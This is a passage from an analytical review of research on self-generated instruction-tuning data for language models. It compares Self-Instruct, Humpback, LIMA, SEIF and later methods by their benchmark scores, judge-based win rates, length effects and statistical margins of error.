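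Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, seem to find the opposite. They paid more than 2,000 people to compare Llama 2 Chat models with GPT-3.5 in over 13,000 conversations, and ran the models on 160 benchmarks. Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the human preferences. But the researchers tested only four models, which differed mainly in size. Larger models tend to be better at nearly everything, so almost any two measures will rise together across these four. With so few models, a correlation also has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant.

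The two studies are consistent if size and tuning affect scores differently. A larger base model usually gains both knowledge and appeal, while further tuning of the same base model can raise its appeal alone. Humpback and LIMA share a base model and differ in tuning, so Schaeffer and colleagues' correlations are weak evidence that the assistant with the higher win rate also knows more.

### Instructions that a program can check

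People certainly want an assistant to do what they ask, but knowledge tests don't measure this. IFEval measures it without a judge. *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025) describes it as 541 prompts with instructions that a program can verify, such as including certain keywords, answering in a particular language or formatting the response as JSON, a standard data format. Strict scoring checks the response as it stands, while loose scoring allows minor changes to it before checking.

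*SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) applied several self-training methods to the same starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its makers had already tuned to follow instructions. It then tested the resulting models on IFEval with loose scoring.

| Method | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.9 |
| Humpback's method | 73.7 |
| Self-rewarding | 76.4 |
| Meta-rewarding | 76.6 |
| SEIF without increasing difficulty | 75.9 |
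| SEIF | 78.6 |

In SEIF, one copy of the model makes instructions harder by adding constraints, and a second copy learns to follow them. Other copies discard contradictory instructions and estimate what share of the constraints each response meets. The first copy's reward is one minus that share, so it learns to add constraints that the second copy still fails to meet.

If two models' results differ on 15% of the prompts, the gap between them has a margin of error of about 3.3 points. In that case, SEIF's gain of 4.7 points is larger than chance would explain, but the gains from the self-rewarding and meta-rewarding methods may not be. Ren and colleagues also found gains of 2.2 to 5.1 points with four other starting models, all already tuned, which makes SEIF's improvement more believable.

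Humpback's method brought no improvement, but this is weak evidence about the original Humpback. Li and colleagues designed their method to turn a base model into an assistant, and a model that already follows instructions well may learn nothing from web pages paired with instructions. They also found that Humpback did poorly on requests for specific formats, such as pictures made of text characters, a weakness IFEval would probably expose.

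SEIF barely changed the model's average over five tests of knowledge and reasoning, which rose from 27.7 to 28.0. Self-training can therefore make a model better at following explicit constraints without a comparable gain in knowledge, at least in a model that has already been tuned. The training resembled IFEval, though, since both consist largely of constraints added to ordinary requests. IFEval also doesn't check whether a response makes sense, so nonsense can pass if it includes every required keyword in valid JSON.

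### Requests without a correct answer

Tests with known answers leave out much of what people use assistants for, which is a fair argument for win rates. A request for a wedding toast or for advice on a difficult colleague has no single correct answer. Generating text was the most common use among the requests that Ouyang and colleagues collected from OpenAI's customers, and MMLU doesn't test it. Raghavendra and colleagues' mathematics model might well write a worse toast than their LIMA model, despite its higher accuracy.

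Schaeffer and colleagues' study supports this reply. Most measures rose together across their four models, but two kinds of request had no correlation with most benchmarks. These were open question answering and help with language, such as making the sentence "I need you to stop parking in my space" friendlier.

A model can get better at following checkable instructions without getting much better at writing. SEIF raised the scores of all five starting models on IFEval, which tests such instructions, but only one model improved substantially on WritingBench, a test of writing, gaining 6.6 points. The other four models' WritingBench scores changed by between −0.1 and 1.1 points. G-Zero's results with its Qwen base model followed the same pattern.

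This omission could be important for Humpback. More than half of the 41 responses that Li and colleagues count as improved were advice, writing or recipes. Humpback's multiple-choice scores would not reflect any real improvement in those responses. Judges also have no stored answers to check these kinds of response against, so they have the most freedom to reward length and tone.

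## Retraining on the same base model

Most of the comparisons so far were between finished assistants, which differ in much more than how their makers got the training data. To test the data alone, researchers can tune several copies of one base model on different datasets and compare the results. For the test to be fair, every copy needs the same training recipe, decoding settings and amount of data, and a comparable amount of human labour.

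The base model can matter more than everything else. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) tuned four base models of about 7 billion parameters on the same data mixture. The models' AlpacaEval win rates ranged from 23.5% for Pythia to 57.3% for Llama 2. The training recipe includes how many times the model goes through the data and when training stops. Decoding settings control how the software picks each word of a response, for instance whether it always takes the most likely one. Human labour belongs on the list because the makers of self-bootstrapped assistants claim to save it.

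The table shows how the two best-known comparisons do on these points.

| | Self-Instruct | InstructGPT 001 | Humpback 65B | LIMA 65B | Guanaco 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-3 | GPT-3 | LLaMA 65B | LLaMA 65B | LLaMA 65B |
| Training examples | 82,439 | Not public | 45,021 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Human-annotated examples | 175 | Not public | 3,200 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Training recipe | Two passes, mostly OpenAI's default settings | Not public | Ordinary tuning, batches of 32 | Stopping point picked by hand, between 5 and 10 passes | Low-memory method that trains few parameters |
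| Decoding | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0.7 and a penalty for repeated words, in its makers' own study | Not given by Humpback's makers |

Self-Instruct and InstructGPT 001 share a base model and decoding settings, but OpenAI's data and training recipe are private. A near-tie between them therefore can't show how useful a generated training example is compared with a human-written one.

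Humpback's win over LIMA is weak evidence that self-made data can replace human work, because Humpback used more than three times as many human-annotated examples as LIMA and 45 times as many examples in total. The number of examples is also a crude measure of labour. Zhou and colleagues wrote 200 of LIMA's responses themselves, whereas one volunteer wrote each of Humpback's 3,200 human-annotated responses and others ranked it above the alternatives.

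Guanaco is the better comparison for this purpose because its 9,000 examples came from the same volunteers as Humpback's 3,200. Humpback beat it with about a third as many annotated examples. But their training methods differed, and Li and colleagues did not retrain Guanaco with Humpback's method.

### Twelve datasets on LLaMA 13B

*How Far Can Camels Go?* is the broadest check of Self-Instruct's data. Wang, Ivison and colleagues tuned LLaMA 13B separately on 12 public datasets. They put all the data into one chat format, trained on each dataset for two passes at the same learning rate, and mostly had the models generate text by choosing the most likely next word. The study isn't fully independent, because Yizhong Wang was the first author of both this paper and Self-Instruct, but if anything that makes the poor result for Self-Instruct easier to believe.

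The table shows eight of the datasets. ShareGPT consists of conversations that users had with chatbots and chose to publish. The lengths are presumably in tokens. The programming column gives the share of problems that the model solved at least once in ten attempts.

| Training data | Writer of the responses | Average response length | MMLU | Programming | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
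| None | – | – | 42.3 | 28.6 | – |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 29 | 30.4 | 12.5 | 5.0% |
| Unnatural Instructions | InstructGPT 002 | 24 | 46.4 | 23.9 | 8.4% |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | People, for research datasets | 39 | 49.7 | 12.9 | 4.2% |
| Dolly | Employees of Databricks | 91 | 45.6 | 31.0 | 13.7% |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 65 | 45.0 | 29.9 | 21.9% |
| Open Assistant | Volunteers | 213 | 43.3 | 31.9 | 58.1% |
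| Alpaca's instructions, new responses | GPT-4 | 162 | 46.9 | 36.6 | 63.1% |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT and other models | 358 | 49.3 | 34.1 | 70.5% |

Training on Self-Instruct's data lowered the model's scores on all five benchmarks with known answers, and Self-Instruct was the only one of the 12 datasets that lowered the MMLU score. It fell to 30.4, not much better than the 25 expected from guessing among four options. Five worked examples in the prompt raised it to only 32.1, compared with 46.4 for untuned LLaMA, so confusion about the question format probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

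Self-Instruct's win rate of 5.0% has a margin of error of 1.5 points, so chance can't explain the 53-point gap to Open Assistant. The number of examples can't explain it either, since Self-Instruct had 82,439 and Open Assistant had 34,795. However, Open Assistant's responses are much longer and contain at least three times as much text in total.

The study also fails to reproduce one of Self-Instruct's better-controlled results. In the human ratings by Wang and colleagues, GPT-3 did far better when trained on Self-Instruct data than on Super-NaturalInstructions. When the study trained LLaMA on each dataset, the two models' win rates against text-davinci-003 differed by less than a point. This comparison may hide part of the original lead, because text-davinci-003 is such a strong opponent that two models of rather different quality can both lose to it almost every time.

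### Unique tokens and human verdicts

Across the 13-billion-parameter models, the win rate in GPT-4's judgments had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in a response. Wang, Ivison and colleagues don't believe that GPT-4 was merely rewarding the number of unique tokens, which seems right. Datasets with long, varied responses often have better responses too, so the correlation can't show how much GPT-4 was rewarding quality and how much it was rewarding length and variety.

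The two versions of Alpaca show the same problem on a smaller scale. They share 52,002 instructions, but GPT-4 rewrote the responses for one version. The rewritten responses were two and a half times as long, and that version's win rate was nearly three times as high, while its MMLU score was only 1.9 points higher.

Eighteen people also compared some of the models on 332 prompts, made up of Self-Instruct's 252 instructions and the 80 Vicuna questions. They were researchers at the Allen Institute for AI or students at the University of Washington, and all had at least a bachelor's degree. They judged whether each response was acceptable, meaning that it answered the request without significant errors or repetition. They also judged which of two responses was more helpful, and whether it was clearly or slightly better.

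This human study helps show whether GPT-4's preferences are a good guide to quality, but it can't confirm the 5.0%, because none of its models was trained on Self-Instruct's data. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 gave a win rate of 48.6% to a 7-billion-parameter model called Tülu, trained partly on responses from OpenAI's models, and 43.4% to a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-written data. But the human raters found the larger model's responses acceptable more often. The larger model also solved 60% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 25% for Tülu.

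GPT-4 and the human raters also had different tasks. GPT-4 chose between each response and text-davinci-003's on all 805 AlpacaEval prompts, while the human raters graded each response on its own for 332 of those prompts. So even when the training recipe is held fixed, a comparison can depend on who rates the responses and how.

### Why GPT-3 did better with the same data

LLaMA's 5.0% win rate is against text-davinci-003, whereas GPT-3's near-parity was with InstructGPT 001. InstructGPT 001 itself wins only 15.2% of the time against text-davinci-003, so if LLaMA had gained as much from the data as GPT-3 did, its win rate should have been near 15%. The change of opponent therefore explains most of the apparent drop, and the remaining shortfall is from about 15% to 5%.

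Different prompts are a less likely explanation, since AlpacaEval includes the instructions that Wang and colleagues wrote for their own test. The grading differed more, because their rater could accept a brief, correct answer, while a judge comparing that answer with a fuller one would usually prefer the fuller one. Self-Instruct's responses average only 19 words, so a model trained on them learns to be brief.

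Unnatural Instructions has even shorter responses than Self-Instruct, and its win rate is also below 10%, but training on it raised the MMLU score by 4 points, whereas training on Self-Instruct lowered it by 12. Short responses can therefore explain a low win rate, but not the loss on MMLU. Wang, Ivison and colleagues blame the model that generated Self-Instruct's data, which was base GPT-3, whereas OpenAI had already tuned the model behind Unnatural Instructions to follow instructions. This explanation is plausible, given that only 54% of Self-Instruct's examples had no problems, but the two datasets also started from different seed tasks.

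The base model also changed, from GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters to LLaMA with 13 billion. More importantly, LLaMA was trained on another model's output, which by the definition used here makes it a distilled model with an unusually poor teacher, not a self-bootstrapped assistant. When GPT-3 was trained on its own responses, even the wrong ones reflected what it had already learned, so they may have done less damage. The experiment is strong evidence that the published dataset is poor, but weaker evidence against the method. Testing the method would require training LLaMA on instructions and responses it wrote itself.

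### The slope of Humpback's learning curve

Li and colleagues ran controlled tests of their own data. They tuned LLaMA 7B on eight amounts of data, from 100 to 51,200 examples, and used the same batch size and number of training steps for every dataset at a given amount. They then fitted the win rates against text-davinci-003 with the line

*w* = *α* log *N* + *C*

where *w* is the win rate, *N* is the number of examples and *C* sets the height of the line. The slope *α* shows how fast the win rate rises as the data grow.

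| Training data | Source | *α* |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | Open Assistant examples plus self-made pairs | 6.95 |
| WizardLM | Distilled from OpenAI models | 5.69 |
| Alpaca's instructions, new responses | Distilled from GPT-4 | 5.40 |
| Vicuna | Distilled from OpenAI models | 4.53 |
| Open Assistant | Volunteers | 4.43 |
| LIMA | Websites and the researchers | 2.86 |
| Alpaca | Distilled from an OpenAI model | 1.99 |
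| FLAN v2 | Research datasets | 0.22 |

Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the data adds the same number of points. Li and colleagues don't say which logarithm they used. If it was the natural logarithm, doubling adds 6.95 × 0.69 = 4.8 points for Humpback's data and 2.0 for LIMA's. If it was base 10, the gains are 2.1 and 0.9. Either way, doubling Humpback's data adds about 2.4 times as many points as doubling LIMA's.

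A steeper slope doesn't mean that a model is better at any particular size, because the height *C* also counts. Two lines with slopes *α*₁ and *α*₂ and heights *C*₁ and *C*₂ cross where

log *N* = (*C*₁ − *C*₂) / (*α*₂ − *α*₁)

Suppose LIMA's data were 10 points ahead at 100 examples. With natural logarithms, Humpback's would catch up at about 1,150 examples, and LIMA's would be the better choice for anyone with fewer. In practice, WizardLM's data has a lower slope than Humpback's, yet a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 190,000 WizardLM examples reached 86.3% on AlpacaEval, ahead of the much larger Humpback 65B.

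LIMA's slope is also very uncertain. The dataset has only 1,000 examples, so it covers only the two smallest of the eight amounts, 100 and 800. Even if Li and colleagues added a point at 1,000, the line would be fitted to only three points. If they used about 250 prompts, as in their other tests of this model, and the verdict differed between the two amounts on 30% of them, the difference between the two win rates has a margin of error of 6.8 percentage points. Dividing by the natural logarithm of 800/100, which is 2.08, gives a margin of 3.3 for the slope, which is larger than the slope itself.

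The comparison with Open Assistant is more useful, since that dataset is large enough for a proper curve. Humpback's curve is steeper, which matters in practice because producing self-made examples takes computing time rather than human labour. However, the win rates aren't corrected for length. The self-made pairs have longer responses than the human-written ones, so if their share of the data grows, some of the slope could come from longer answers.

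LIMA (Zhou et al.) had found little benefit from tuning LLaMA 7B on more data of the same kind. That need not conflict with Humpback's result. LIMA attributes the diminishing returns to a lack of new kinds of prompt, and Humpback's web pages added unusual tasks that the seed examples lacked.

### Selection and seed data

Li and colleagues also trained LLaMA 7B on the self-made pairs without the human-written seed examples. With unselected pairs, the win rate stayed flat or fell as the amount of data grew. With selected pairs, it rose but did not exceed the win rate from seed data alone. Only training on both the seed data and selected pairs did clearly better than training on the seed data alone.

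Humpback's steep slope therefore comes from the mixture of human seed examples and self-made data. Li and colleagues suggest that the seed examples show the model what an assistant's answer looks like, while the web pages broaden the range of tasks. This explanation is reasonable, and it implies that the self-made data supplements human examples. A group that already has 3,200 good human examples can improve its model cheaply this way, but the experiment gives no reason to think the group could do without those examples.

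Li and colleagues ran a smaller test that isolates the effect of data selection. They had three models choose training pairs, then tuned LLaMA 7B on 100 pairs from each model's selection.

| Model that selected the pairs | Share of selected pairs that were good | Share of good pairs that it found | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on seed data only | 44% | 9% | 35.7% |
| After one round of self-training | 52% | 44% | 37.7% |
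| GPT-4 | 88% | 92% | 41.0% |

They think the result explains why repeating the selection helps. The order of the win rates fits that explanation, but each has a standard error of about 3 points, so even the lead of GPT-4's selection could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the second model selects better, mainly because it found nearly five times as many of the good pairs.

### Equal amounts of data on Llama 2

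*Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared Humpback's data directly with Self-Instruct's, which none of the tests above did. It also introduced a successor to Humpback's method. Three of Humpback's makers, including its first author, Xian Li, worked on the paper. In the new method, as in Humpback's, a model writes instructions for web texts and selects the best pairs. Llama 2 Chat 70B then rewrites each text into a better response. Because Llama 2 Chat is already a finished assistant, the new data are partly distilled.

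They tuned Llama 2 70B on 51,200 examples from each source except Humpback, which had only 41,800. The table gives the raw win rate against text-davinci-003 and the length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, as scored by two judges. Open Orca pairs research tasks with GPT-4's answers.

| Training data | Average response length, in tokens | Raw win rate, GPT-4 as judge | Length-controlled, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Length-controlled, Claude 3 Opus as judge |
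|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method, selected and rewritten | 468 | 91.7% | 16.7% | 19.1% |
| New method, rewritten without selection | 449 | 90.5% | 17.4% | 21.5% |
| ShareGPT | 318 | 88.6% | 18.4% | 19.1% |
| Humpback | 442 | 88.2% | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Open Orca | 181 | 87.3% | 17.0% | 16.4% |
| Alpaca's instructions, GPT-4's responses | 163 | 86.2% | 17.2% | 17.0% |
| Self-Instruct | 37 | 78.5% | 12.2% | 13.2% |

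Models trained on Humpback's data did about as well as models trained on conversations with ChatGPT or answers from GPT-4, which is a good result for data that needed no stronger model. With length control, Humpback's data fell slightly behind those sources when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, but Claude ranked it above both datasets with GPT-4's answers. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a GPT-4 judge may favour models trained on its own outputs, and the difference between the two judges' rankings is consistent with that. But nearly all the length-controlled gaps between these sources are within the margin of error, which is about 3.5 points if we treat the scores as ordinary win rates.

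Length control also removes most of the new method's advantage over Humpback's data. The raw lead of 3.6 points is larger than chance would explain, but the length-controlled lead is 0.8 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

Self-Instruct's data came last on every measure, nearly 10 points behind Humpback's on the raw measure. Still, a win rate of 78.5% is remarkable for data that had produced 5.0% on LLaMA 13B. The larger base model can't explain the increase, because Llama 2 7B also reached 65.1% with 12,800 Self-Instruct examples, while LLaMA 7B reached 4.0% in the study by Wang, Ivison and colleagues.

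The difference almost certainly comes from Humpback's 3,200 Open Assistant examples, which Nguyen and colleagues added to every dataset. They labelled those examples with the "AI Assistant" sentence that Humpback's makers had used, and added the same sentence to the test prompts. So the model could learn to write long, helpful answers from the volunteers' examples and use that style in the test, whatever else it had learned. The loss of knowledge also disappeared. On MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 35.2 with Self-Instruct's data and 35.1 with Humpback's.

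Adding the same human examples to every training set makes the comparison fair, but it then measures how much each source adds to good human examples. Without a model trained on the 3,200 human examples alone, the table can't show whether Self-Instruct's data helped at all. Nguyen and colleagues also tried two test prompts per model and kept the higher win rate, which probably raised all the scores a little without favouring any one dataset.

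### Replications from 2025

Humpback writes instructions for existing texts, which Li and colleagues call backtranslation. This method did much worse in a test without seed examples. In *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared their own method with several others on the base model Llama 3 8B. They used the same settings throughout and averaged five training runs per dataset to reduce the role of luck. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

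| Training data | Examples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.2% |
| Alpaca | 52,000 | 4.2% |
| Backtranslation | 100,000 | 5.2% |
| ShareGPT | 112,000 | 9.9% |
| WildChat (users' conversations with OpenAI models) | 652,000 | 14.6% |
| Magpie (instructions and responses from Llama 3 70B Instruct) | 100,000 | 23.6% |
| Web Reconstruction | 100,000 | 25.3% |

Backtranslation and Web Reconstruction started from the same web documents, and both used Llama 3 70B Instruct as the generator. The main difference is that backtranslation uses the web text itself as the response, while Web Reconstruction has the model write a new one. The fivefold difference in win rate suggests that raw web text is a poor example to train on, at least by the judge's standards.

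This isn't a replication of Humpback, though. Jiang and colleagues list backtranslation as needing no human effort, so they seem to have left out the seed examples that Li and colleagues found essential. They also drew 15% of the documents from the code-sharing site GitHub and 15% from mathematical web pages, which are rarely written like answers to a user. Because a finished assistant wrote the instructions, the test provides little evidence about a model that teaches itself. Jiang and colleagues were also promoting a competing method, so they had less reason to make this one work as well as possible.

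In *CYCLE-INSTRUCT*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) held even the text nearly constant. They took 20,000 pairs of Alpaca's instructions and GPT-4's responses, and kept only the instruction from half of them and only the response from the other half. They then used backtranslation to recover the missing instructions, using 5%, 10% or 20% of the original pairs as a guide. They tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the results and averaged its scores on four benchmarks with known answers.

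The base model scored 47.1, and training on all the original pairs raised this to 55.0. The six versions of backtranslation scored between 49.6 and 50.8, which is about 40% of the gain from the original pairs, and those with more human-paired examples did no better. With 15,000 pairs from Dolly, which has human-written responses, backtranslation barely raised the score on average, while the original pairs raised it to 53.5. Some of the shortfall may come from having less training data, because backtranslation starts from a response and can't use instructions whose responses were removed.

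Shen and colleagues propose a method that trains on instructions and responses without pairing them. One copy of the model answers the instructions, another writes instructions for the responses, and each learns to reconstruct the original text from what the other wrote. The method scored 53.2 with the Alpaca data and 51.1 with Dolly's, fairly close to the scores from training on the original pairs. A model can therefore largely match instructions to responses by itself. But people or GPT-4 had written the responses, and these benchmarks don't measure how helpful the model's longer answers are.
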